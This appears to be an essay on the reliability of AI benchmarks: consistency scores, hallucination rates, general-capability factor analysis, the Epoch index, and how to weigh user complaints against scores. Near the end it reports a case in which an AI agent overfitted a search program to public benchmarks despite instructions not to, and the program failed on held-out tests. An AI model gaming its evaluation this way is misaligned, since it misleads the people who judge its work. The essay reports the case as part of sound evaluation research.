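That seems to conflict with the complaint that Astra does not know what its users want. Perhaps the SemiAnalysis tasks differ from the work those users wanted done. People who post about new models on the day of release are often programmers, and Kan and colleagues found Astra weak at programming. An insurance company might have a much better opinion of it. "Real work", like "intelligence", is not a single criterion, so a test of it has the same problem of choosing representative tasks as any other benchmark.

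### Why averages hide unreliability

A model with a high average score may still disappoint someone who needs it to succeed every time, even on tasks it can do. The benchmark by Kelly and colleagues measures this kind of reliability with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those in each family require the same skill but vary in their details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

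If a model gets a question right in c of its six tries, its single-try score on that question is c/6. Its consistency score is the chance that four tries, picked at random from the six, are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83% but a consistency score of 5/15, or 33%. The researchers multiply the consistency scores of a family's four questions to get the family's score, which is the chance that the model answers correctly in all 16 tries.

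The five best models averaged only 86% on this stricter measure. The table shows how small differences in single-try scores become large ones.

| Model | Single tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Lack of ability explains only part of the shortfall. Almost every model correctly answered at least one question in nearly every family on at least one of its six tries. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

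The same arithmetic applies to long jobs. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the model would complete 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of such jobs. It would look nearly perfect on a test of single steps but fail almost half of the jobs. At 99% per step, it would complete 82% of them, so a two-point difference on the test could become a difference of more than 25 points at work.

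Independence is a strong assumption, and it did not hold for Astra. If its mistakes had been spread randomly over all tries, a 97.8% success rate would have given 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, on the stricter measure. It scored 92.4% because it mostly made its mistakes on the same few questions every time. Similarly, if the 20 steps of a job are much alike, a model will tend to get them all right or all wrong, and will complete more than 54% of such jobs. It may also notice a mistake and fix it. Predictable failures are also easier to work around, because a user can learn which tasks not to give the model.

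Astra was the most consistent of the 18 models and Fable 5.2 came ninth, although Fable ranked above Astra on Epoch's work. The results therefore do not support the idea that Astra disappoints people because it is careless with easy tasks. Refusals lowered Fable's score a little, but it would have scored only 76.9% even if Kelly and colleagues had counted refusals and other non-answers as correct. Astra's users say it is bad at working out what they want, which these questions do not require because they have definite answers.

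The benchmark also probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because its makers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so somebody who works only with text would see fewer failures. Volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, a lower score than the best models achieved, but nobody measured how consistently people answer the variations.

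### What happens when a model does not know

An average score can also hide what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Fable 5.2 is more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. But accuracy counts only correct answers, so a model scores the same whether it answers wrongly or says it doesn't know.

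Artificial Analysis therefore also reports how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly, which it calls the hallucination rate. Astra's rate at maximum effort was 59%. In an October article about Gemini 4 Carbon, the firm had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 out of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, so it gives about 80 answers, of which 37% are false. The second guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so it gives 52 answers, of which about 4% are false. Both have an accuracy of 50%. A user who can check every answer may prefer the first model, since its guesses do little harm, but one who can't would be much better off with the second and could reasonably call the first worse despite the equal scores.

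A warning helps a user decide which answers to check. Kelly and colleagues had Fable 5.2 examine the models' failures on their easy questions, and it found that Anthropic's models had expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of them, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, found a smaller difference: 26% for Anthropic, 10% for Google and 6% for OpenAI. The researchers did not examine correct answers, so Anthropic's models may express doubt just as often when they are right, in which case the warnings would be useless.

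### Are the studies too small?

A defender of benchmarks may object that studies like METR's and Epoch's are too small to set against tests with hundreds or thousands of tasks. METR's study had four maintainers, and Epoch's had 11 tasks, all from one organization.

METR's main result is unlikely to be due to chance. The 24.2-point gap is nine times its standard error and appeared in each of the three projects. But that standard error reflects the number of changes, not the number of maintainers or projects. All three projects are mature Python tools whose maintainers may be stricter than most programmers. A company that wants a quick script might accept code that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject.

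Epoch's comparison of two models is less certain. Suppose the difference between their scores typically varies by 25 points from one task to another. With 11 tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. An observed difference of 17 points would then probably be real, but the true difference could be as small as 2 or 3. On a different set of tasks the order of the models might change, as it did in the test by Kan and colleagues.

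Larger studies have also tested models on paid work. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes how the freelance marketplace Upwork tested three models on 322 jobs that clients had posted and freelancers had completed. Experts wrote between five and 20 requirements for each job, and a model completed a job only if it met every critical and important one. This rule is much stricter than averaging scores across requirements, because a model that independently meets each of ten such requirements 95% of the time would complete only about 60% of the jobs. But the choice of jobs should have favored the models, since Upwork chose clearly defined, fixed-price jobs and left out open-ended ones.

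The size of the gap depends heavily on what a study counts as success. In late 2025, the best agent in Scale AI's Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of a set of whole freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% involved incomplete or unusable files, such as videos that broke off early. At about the same time, an MIT study found that models produced "minimally sufficient" work, usable without edits, on roughly 65% of its tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that the chance of superior work never exceeded 50%, however long the task. Both results are about a year old, so a buyer can't use either to judge how often today's models succeed.

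### Would feedback close the gap?

The objection that the models had no feedback is stronger. When a maintainer rejects a human developer's change, the developer reads the comments, revises the change and resubmits it. The models in METR's study could not do this, while the human fixes had already been through this process. If a maintainer rejected a change only because a function had a confusing name, the model could probably correct it in seconds. The study therefore measures how much of the models' work is ready on the first submission, not how much they could finish with feedback.

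Anyone paying for the work, though, also has to count the time people spend helping the model. A maintainer who has to read three versions of a change and comment on each may save no time. METR points out that its finding makes the slowdown in its 2025 trial a little less surprising. The slowdown was surprising because the best models of the time could already solve about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But the developers in the trial had to review and repair the models' output, and a pass rate does not include that work.

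Models sometimes fall short even when they get feedback. In a test by Epoch, models tried to invent a technique for training AI that would match one from a recent paper they had never seen. They could run experiments and learn from the results, using computing time worth thousands of dollars. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the models' best efforts achieved only 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' technique. This was a single, very demanding problem, and comments from an experienced researcher might have helped more than experimental results did. But the models in Epoch's November test also settled for their first attempts, even though they could have written a second draft before submitting their work.

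METR proposes comparing how long an AI agent and a human developer take to produce a finished change, including every round of review and correction. The maintainers in its study had already estimated how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change themselves. A study that also recorded the time spent on corrections could show whether a model that fails on its first submission still saves its users work.

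## What a leaderboard shows about general capability

A leaderboard that ranks models by general capability usually combines many tests, and the combination may be more accurate than any one of them. Broken tasks and lenient graders are faults of particular tests, so they may not justify distrusting every such leaderboard, as many people do.

One well-known objection to such rankings would apply even if every test were flawless. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares a benchmark for general ability to the Everything in the Whole Wide World Museum, which Grover visits in a Sesame Street picture book. He walks through rooms of sorted objects and finally reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, are likewise finite, and somebody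 with particular interests chose what went into them. Researchers nevertheless treated high scores as progress towards seeing, or understanding language, in general. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmark makers to name the specific task they were testing and claim no more than that.

No list of tasks covers all intellectual work, and no one can draw a random sample of that work. But a measurement can be informative about things it leaves out. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature under the tongue learns about the whole body, because the same blood circulates through all of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's abilities are connected in a similar way.

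Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, gives the optimistic reply. Each mathematics benchmark may have its own problems, but many of them together should give a better estimate of mathematical ability than one does. In the earlier example of a test score, ability accounted for 49% of the variance. If ten such tests have nothing else in common, its share of the variance in their average is

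0.49 / (0.49 + 0.51/10) ≈ 0.91,

or 91%. Leaked answers on one of the ten would then do little harm.

The calculation fails if the tests share a fault. Suppose 20 of the remaining 51 percentage points come from something all ten tests share, such as the multiple-choice format. Ability then accounts for 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.20 + 0.31/10), or 68%, of the variance in the average score, and adding a thousand more tests of the same kind could not raise that above 71%.

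### How to find a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among many test scores. Researchers look for one by taking a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculating the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose mathematics correlates at 0.56 with programming and at 0.63 with factual knowledge, while programming and knowledge correlate at 0.72. If the tests have only one factor in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. The only positive loadings that fit are 0.7 for mathematics, 0.8 for programming and 0.9 for knowledge. The factor then accounts for the average of their squares, about 65% of the variance in the scores. A model's position on the factor is roughly a weighted average of its scores, with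 the most weight on the tests with the highest loadings.

Three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations, so this result is not yet evidence that one factor is enough. A fourth test can check this. If a test of reading charts correlates at 0.42 with mathematics, its loading must be 0.6, and it should correlate at 0.48 with programming and 0.54 with knowledge. If it correlates at 0.75 with programming instead, those two tests have something else in common, and the researchers need a second factor.

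Charles Spearman introduced this kind of analysis in 1904, after he noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence, and psychologists still disagree about what it is. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If there are thousands of unrelated small skills, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 60% of them, any two tests will overlap and their scores will correlate at about 0.6. Factor analysis will then find a general factor, but it will only reflect how many of the skills each test-taker has.

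The same may be true of AI models. If so, a ranking by the general factor would still help predict how models do on new tests that draw on the same skills, but it would not be a valid measure of general capability in Borsboom and colleagues' sense.

### The first results

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Across 29 models' scores on HELM, a large collection of tests, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. Three factors described the scores best, which the researchers named comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word in a text). Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling. The sample was very small for this kind of analysis. With 29 models, a single observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from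 about 0.24 to 0.77.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models. They took 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They expected to find the abilities that a leading theory of human intelligence describes, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that structure did not fit the scores. A simpler structure fit, with a general factor for all the tests and a second factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge. The general factor, which they called artificial general ability, had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

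In both studies, larger models tended to score higher on the main factor. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values in a model that training adjusts. In Ilić and Gignac's data, model size accounted for a quarter of the variance in the general factor.

### Is the factor only size?

Larger models usually do better on almost everything, and researchers can predict much of the improvement from size alone. Human test-takers have no equivalent. Kearns therefore suspected that the supposed general ability was just an indirect measure of size, and tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. Each model had answered 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, including sets on sarcasm, logical deduction, and what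 shape a piece of code would draw.

Scores on the sets correlated at 0.64 on average. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the sets shared. Model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

Kearns then built what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model, which has two steps:

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

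score = loadings × abilities + error

Size influences each of the five abilities, but each also has a remainder that size doesn't explain, so two models of the same size can differ. The error term covers whatever is peculiar to one set of questions, such as an odd format. Kearns also made the relation between ability and score S-shaped, because a score cannot rise above 100% and even a very weak model gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

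In this analysis the dominant factor disappeared. The largest accounted for 41% of the common variance, the second for 36% and the third for 14%. The first mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects, the second for sarcasm and judgments about causes, and the third for keeping track of things over several steps. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been "illusory", a stand-in for model size.

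Kearns's figures do not fully support that conclusion. The thesis also reports a version with the S-shaped relation but without size, in which the main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before. The S-shaped relation therefore removed the dominant factor whether or not the analysis included size. Kearns separately subtracted the value predicted by size alone from each score, and the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of similar size, those that were better at one task still tended to be better at the others.

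A factor can also rise with size and still reflect general ability. Children's scores on a vocabulary test rise with age because older children know more words. The test would be just a stand-in for age only if it could not distinguish between children of the same age. Similarly, the remaining correlation of 0.48 is evidence against the general factor being only size.

Kearns next checked how well the estimated abilities predict results on a new test. Kearns estimated each model's abilities from 18 of the 19 sets, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to scores on the remaining set, and then predicted the scores of the best 20% on that set. The table gives the average squared error on a transformed scale; lower errors are better.

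| Prediction from | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Principal components, which have no separate error term for each test | 1.473 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |

The structured model's advantage over principal components is not statistically significant. The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but if the two methods were equally good, it would do at least that well about 18% of the time. One set, about what time of day a person could have gone somewhere, accounts for 70% of the difference between the two averages.

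The comparison with size matters more for the dispute about leaderboards. Both methods that used other test scores predicted scores better than size did on all 19 sets. A model's results on some tests are a much better guide to its results on others than its size is.

However, all 19 sets come from one benchmark and use multiple-choice questions, so part of what they have in common may be skill at that format. Kearns kept the near-duplicate models that Ilić and Gignac had removed, so the sample contains less independent evidence than the same number of distinct models would. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 because its tests did not cover newer models' skills in reasoning and acting as agents.

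### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a general ranking that includes current models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale. A plain average would not work, because different models have scores on different benchmarks. It would rank a 2023 model with 90% on grade-school mathematics above a 2025 model with 25% on research-level problems. Epoch AI reports that an early version of the index used 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, so about 80% of the possible combinations were missing.

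Examiners have the same difficulty when pupils sit different papers, and Epoch borrowed their solution, item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch gives each model one capability value and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It estimates all of these together from the benchmark results, without using the model's size, developer or release date. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes as capability rises above or falls below that point.

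For example, the ARC-AGI puzzles have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty, and 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59% there. To go from 20% to 80%, a model would need to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

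Epoch set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. The index can therefore rank one model above another without showing that either is good enough for a job. The two top-ranked models both fell short when Hong tested them on Epoch's own work.

The formula gives each model one capability value, so it would produce a ranking even if models' abilities were unrelated. The existence of the index is therefore not evidence that general capability exists. Readers can still check how well one number describes the results. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Grok 3 had the same index value, 138.07, but on a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, Claude scored 36% and Grok 56%.

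### Ahead overall and behind in programming

GPT-6 Astra, near the top of the ranking, was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall in Lee's breakdown but three points behind in software engineering. A programmer who switched to Astra because of its overall lead and then found it worse at programming could have been right, even if the overall scores were also correct. Similarly, a decathlon champion may lose the 1,500 meters to someone who finished tenth overall without there being any error in the scoring.

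A two-point lead is also small. On a benchmark whose difficulty lies midway between the two models, it corresponds to a score difference of about 4 percentage points if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope, and about 10 if it has ARC-AGI's. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 an index value of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for Astra and Fable are about as wide, it is uncertain which model is ahead. The software figures probably rest on fewer benchmarks, so the three-point gap there may be uncertain too.

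Suppose performance in a practitioner's field has a loading of 0.7 on general capability, and all the variables are normally distributed. If one model is half a standard deviation ahead of another in general capability, the weaker model will still be better in that field about 36% of the time. If the lead is two standard deviations, this falls to about 8%. So it would not be surprising if the second-best model overall were the best for a practitioner's work, but it would be quite surprising if a model from far down the list were.

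These exceptions follow a pattern. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch found that the first dimension of benchmark scores was general capability. The second separated models that were relatively good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out at the agentic end. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 on the mathematics exam fits this pattern, and so does Astra's weaker showing against Fable in software. Someone who uses models as programming agents could consistently find Claude better than its overall rank suggests without being biased in its favor.

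A model's rank by average score depends on which tests are included. Suppose model A scores 80% on every mathematics test and 60% on every programming test, while model B scores 70% and 72%. With six mathematics tests and four programming tests, A leads by 72 to 70.8. With five of each, B leads by 71 to 70, though neither model has changed. If A were better at both subjects, no mix of these tests could put B ahead. A lead that holds across most of the tests is therefore much more informative than a narrow lead in the total.

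In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.2 three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while Epoch's index had them roughly level. *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, from Artificial Analysis, lists evaluations of business workflows, work with professional documents and a model's tendency to make things up. A leaderboard that gives these more weight will favor different models from one that gives more weight to mathematics.

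An average can also rise while something a practitioner cares about gets worse. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on long office tasks, the model received a higher overall rating than its predecessor and produced better analysis, but its presentation was worse. A consultant who mainly needed attractive slides could truthfully have reported a decline.

Statistical weighting still involves choice. Epoch's method gives more weight to the benchmarks that are most informative about the common scale. Scores on a test of an unusual skill may barely track that scale, so the method will treat much of their variation as noise. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low index value. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same limitation in individual tests. Its example, SWE-Bench Pro, is more sensitive to agentic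 programming skill than to mathematical skill, though somewhat sensitive to both.

### People do not train for IQ tests

Valentine made a more fundamental objection by comparing benchmarks with Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. A score of 160 is enough to make a reasonable guess about a person's earnings and health, because scores correlate with both in the population. Valentine thought this works partly because people don't train for the test and the human brain wasn't designed to do well on it, whereas companies train AI models with benchmarks in mind.

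The objection is strongest when applied to a single model. If one person memorizes the answers to Raven's matrices, the correlation between scores and job performance in the whole population stays almost the same, but that person's score is useless for predicting how well they will work. Similarly, even with a correlation found across thousands of models, a leaderboard could be fairly accurate for most of them and badly wrong about the one a buyer is considering, if its developer tuned it to the tests.

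Epoch AI's 2025 data include an extreme case of a benchmark score out of line with a model's other results. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the much larger Falcon-40B both had an index value of about 104, but the Qwen model solved 66% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, while Falcon solved 25%. Models that solved about 70% typically had index values near 117, so anyone who judged the Qwen model's general capability by GSM8K alone would have overestimated it by about 13 points on the index, which also takes its other results into account. The table doesn't show whether Alibaba tuned the model to such problems, trained it on leaked answers or just made it good at arithmetic.

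A broad index offers some protection against a company tuning its model to one test, but little if the company tunes it to most of the tests. A score far above what the formula predicts is a reason to look at that test more closely. Epoch admits in its FAQ that developers can optimize for benchmarks and that its index will then overestimate some models. Epoch also prefers widely used benchmarks, which companies have the most reason to target.

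High correlations between benchmarks don't show how much companies have tuned their models for them. Scores would also correlate highly if every company prepared its models for the same famous tests and the richest companies prepared most thoroughly. Results on other tests are better evidence. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three dimensions, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variance. They used these dimensions to predict performance on other, more complex tasks. The predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or computing power, even though the models came from different families.

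Those further tasks and the sets that Kearns left out were new to the statistical analyses, but developers could have trained their models on all of them. Both studies therefore show that models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others, but not that the scores reflect real ability. Kagi's unpublished questions and GSM1k's newly written problems test this better, and neither gave evidence that the leading models' high scores came mainly from memorized answers. However, they cover short puzzles and school mathematics, and both results predate the current models.

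Scores on Raven's matrices are informative about people because researchers have compared them with things outside the test, such as earnings. Studies of a general factor in AI models mostly compare benchmarks with other benchmarks. Valentine complained that people assume a model with a gold medal from the Mathematical Olympiad will have the other abilities of a great mathematician. Those abilities tend to go together in humans, but researchers have to measure whether they do in models. The few comparisons with real work are not all reassuring. For example, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the same index value but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks.

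Even a genuine correlation is less useful to people who consider only the best models. Kearns's average correlation of 0.64 comes from models that range from tiny to very large. Suppose a practitioner compares only leading models, whose scores on one test span a range a quarter as wide. If the relation between the tests is otherwise the same, the expected correlation among those models is only about 0.2. The leaderboard might then be little help in choosing among them, even if it correctly ranks them all above the models of two years earlier.

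## How much a disagreement should change trust in a score

A leaderboard can be accurate for most models but wrong about the one a buyer wants. When users complain about that model, the buyer has to decide how much less to trust its score. Users also complain about models with accurate scores, because the answers are terse, a setting is wrong or they had bad luck. Complaints should therefore lower trust in a score only to the extent that they are more likely when the score is inflated than when it is accurate.

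### Weighing complaints with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Call a score inflated if the model would do clearly worse on new tasks of the same kind, with the same settings. Then

P(inflated, given the evidence) = P(inflated) × P(evidence if inflated) / P(evidence),

where P(evidence) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, whether or not the score is inflated.

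Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 out of 100 published scores are inflated, and that widespread complaints follow 70% of the inflated scores and 40% of the accurate ones. Complaints then follow 14 inflated scores and 32 accurate ones. A buyer who hears widespread complaints about a score should therefore put the chance of inflation at 14/46, or about 30%, up from 20%.

Now suppose the model does badly when engineers compare it blind with equally ranked rivals on fresh tasks. If this happens to 80% of the models with inflated scores (16 of 20) and 10% of the others (8 of 80), the chance that the model's score is inflated is 16 in 24, or about 67%.

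| Evidence | Likelihood if inflated | Likelihood if accurate | Chance of inflation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread complaints | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| No widespread complaints | 30% | 60% | 11% |
| Poor result in the blind comparison | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Good result in the blind comparison | 20% | 90% | 5% |

The blind comparison is much stronger evidence because an accurate score would rarely lead to a poor result. If the buyer hears complaints and the model then does well in the blind comparison, the chance of inflation falls to about 9%, lower than before anyone complained. (This assumes that the complaints and the comparison don't share a source of error.)

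The starting figure matters too. If the chance of inflation starts at 50%, complaints would raise it to 64% and a poor blind result to 89%. A buyer should start with a higher figure when a company has chosen which of its own scores to publish than when an outside group has tested the model on private questions. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, argues that companies' valuations rise when they report good scores and don't fall when "obscure academics" question them. A missing score may also be informative. Chen, in *State of Benchmarks*, points out that OpenAI announced its programming model GPT-5.2-Codex without a score on SWE-bench Verified, so nobody could tell whether it had done worse than its rival.

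A 67% chance that a score is inflated doesn't determine how large the inflation is. If an inflated score is typically 8 points too high, as the worst scores on GSM8K were, the buyer should lower an 85% score by about 5 points (0.67 × 8). That correction could change the order of two models with close scores, but a leading model would still be a good one.

### Why a hundred complaints may count as one

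Evidence multiplies the odds of inflation by the ratio of the two likelihoods. In the example, the odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and complaints multiply them by 70/40, or 1.75. If ten people tried the model separately and each complaint were independent evidence of that strength, their ten complaints would multiply the odds by 1.75¹⁰, or about 269, and raise the chance of inflation to over 98%.

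Suppose instead that one person tries the model and 99 others repost the complaint without trying it. They would have reposted it whether or not the score was inflated, so each repost has a ratio of 1 and the chance stays at 30%. In practice a few of the 99 will have tried the model first, so a hundred such complaints are slightly stronger evidence than one.

Even complaints from people who tried the model can share a cause. If ten users all ran it in an app that defaults to low effort, that setting could explain all ten complaints, so it would be wrong to treat them as independent and put their joint probability at 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand. The total number of users also matters. A popular model will annoy a hundred people however good it is, and a hundred unhappy people is a lot among 200 customers but very few among a million.

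### Patterns that point to a cause

The 40% in the example covers every reason people complain about a model whose score is accurate. A buyer can often narrow these down by asking who is complaining, about which models, and since when.

| Pattern | Likeliest cause | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One model falls short on many users' private tests, while rivals with similar scores do not | Contamination, tuning or a lucky score | Give that model and its rivals new tasks of the benchmark's kind |
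| All models fall short in one field | The benchmark leaves out something the field needs | Have specialists grade the models' work blind, and compare the grades with the scores |
| Complaints begin on a date without a new release | A change or fault in the service | Rerun saved prompts in the same app and compare the answers with the earlier ones |
| Complaints vanish when the model's name is hidden | Expectation or reputation | Show the same answers to two randomly chosen groups, only one of which sees the names |

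Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* gives a clear example of the check for an inflated score, though the score was for a piece of software, not an AI model. An AI agent spent a month building a text-search program, with instructions not to overfit to the benchmark but no real supervision. On a large public set of speed tests, the program was 1.4 times as fast as what is probably the fastest general-purpose program of its kind. On a second set that Luu had held back, it was about ten times slower, and some searches took too long to finish. When Luu told the agent that hidden tests existed, its improvements carried over to them moderately better.

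When all models fall short in one field, testing them on new tasks like those in the benchmark won't help explain why, because they may do just as well on those. For example, if every leading model disappoints patent lawyers, including the models that lead in programming, the tests may contain nothing like patent law. That is a simpler explanation than every company having tuned its models to the same tests, and it would mean the score may be accurate for what it covers.

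The date of the first complaints is useful only if somebody saved prompts and answers from before that date, because a widely read post can start a wave of complaints overnight, just as a real decline in quality can. If the saved prompts still produce answers as good as before, the post is the more likely cause. Testers need to use the same app as the people complaining, since the faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect the API.

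The easiest check for a company to run on its own staff is to hide the model's name from some of them. If the group that sees the name rates the answers lower, reputation is affecting its judgement. If both groups dislike the answers, the problem is in the answers themselves, though it may be only their tone.

### Should experience overrule scores?

Valentine came close to saying so when he wrote that his own experience would decide his forecasts. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in 2025 of an "evaluation crisis", made the best argument for this position. In his review of that year, he pointed out that a benchmark needs answers a program can check, and that companies can train models on any task with checkable answers. Their teams therefore build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's, and he called this way of training on the test set "a new art form".

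The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, there would be no point in the chain of suppliers building practice environments to teach them particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. On this view, a higher score may show only that a company has trained its model for one more kind of task, and people have to use the model to find out whether it can do anything else.

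Both arguments are good reasons to doubt a score, but neither makes impressions more accurate. The developers in METR's first trial had plenty of experience with AI and were still wrong about whether it saved them time.

Hardly anyone argues that scores should always override practitioners' impressions, but benchmarks have serious defenders. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes benchmarking as a simple trick in which researchers set some data aside as a test, let everyone train on the rest however they like, and rank the results. Critics have long complained that this rewards narrow goals and encourages gaming, but the competition it created drove much of the field's progress.

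Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect defended benchmarks in a 2026 talk, *LLM benchmarks in the time of agents*, while criticizing how people run them. By his estimate, the choice of harness alone can change a score by 15%, equivalent to six to nine months of progress in models. Testers who don't get the most out of a model will underrate it, and so will a user who types a short request into an unfamiliar app. That user's disappointment is therefore weak evidence against a well-run test. But if the harness matters that much, a buyer can't rely on a score that a company got with a harness the buyer won't use.

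The case for trusting a score over practitioners' experience is strongest when nobody could have leaked the answers. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* proposes testing models on open mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. A model that solves one cannot have memorized the solution. Someone who finds the same model useless for writing emails has evidence about how well it writes emails, but no reason to doubt that it solved the problem.

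A third position is that each kind of evidence should correct the other. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) describes users who try a new model, find that it doesn't live up to its benchmark charts, and accuse the company of training for benchmarks at the expense of what users care about. Heiner attributes the gap between score and experience to faults in how people design benchmarks and check answers, and so sees it as a reason to build better benchmarks.

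swelljoe (2026), in *Will It Mythos?*, did this for one model. The blogger doubted that Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos because it was dangerously good at finding security flaws, and suspected that it was just too expensive to offer widely. To get "hard numbers", swelljoe collected nine real bugs that Mythos had found, all probably too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. Each model received the code as it stood before the fix and had to find the bug without being told where to look.

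The blogger's test is better evidence than a suspicion, and anyone can criticize it. Mythos had already found all nine bugs, so the test can show whether other models match Mythos on those bugs, but not how many bugs Mythos misses. The blogger also kept only bugs that Claude Opus 4.7 could recognize when pointed at them, which probably made the test easier for Opus.

I think this third position is right, but it doesn't mean giving scores and impressions equal weight. In the invented example, the blind comparison multiplied the odds by 8, while the complaints multiplied them by 1.75. A careful private test should count for more than a score that a company picked for its launch page, and a well-run benchmark should count for more than a first impression.

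### What happened after 2025

In spring 2025, people could extrapolate from rising scores or trust the impression that progress had stalled. Valentine thought that models had not improved much since August 2024 at new kinds of task or at doing a larger share of people's work. Todd has since compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026), and the table gives some of the results. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems, and task length is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

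| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

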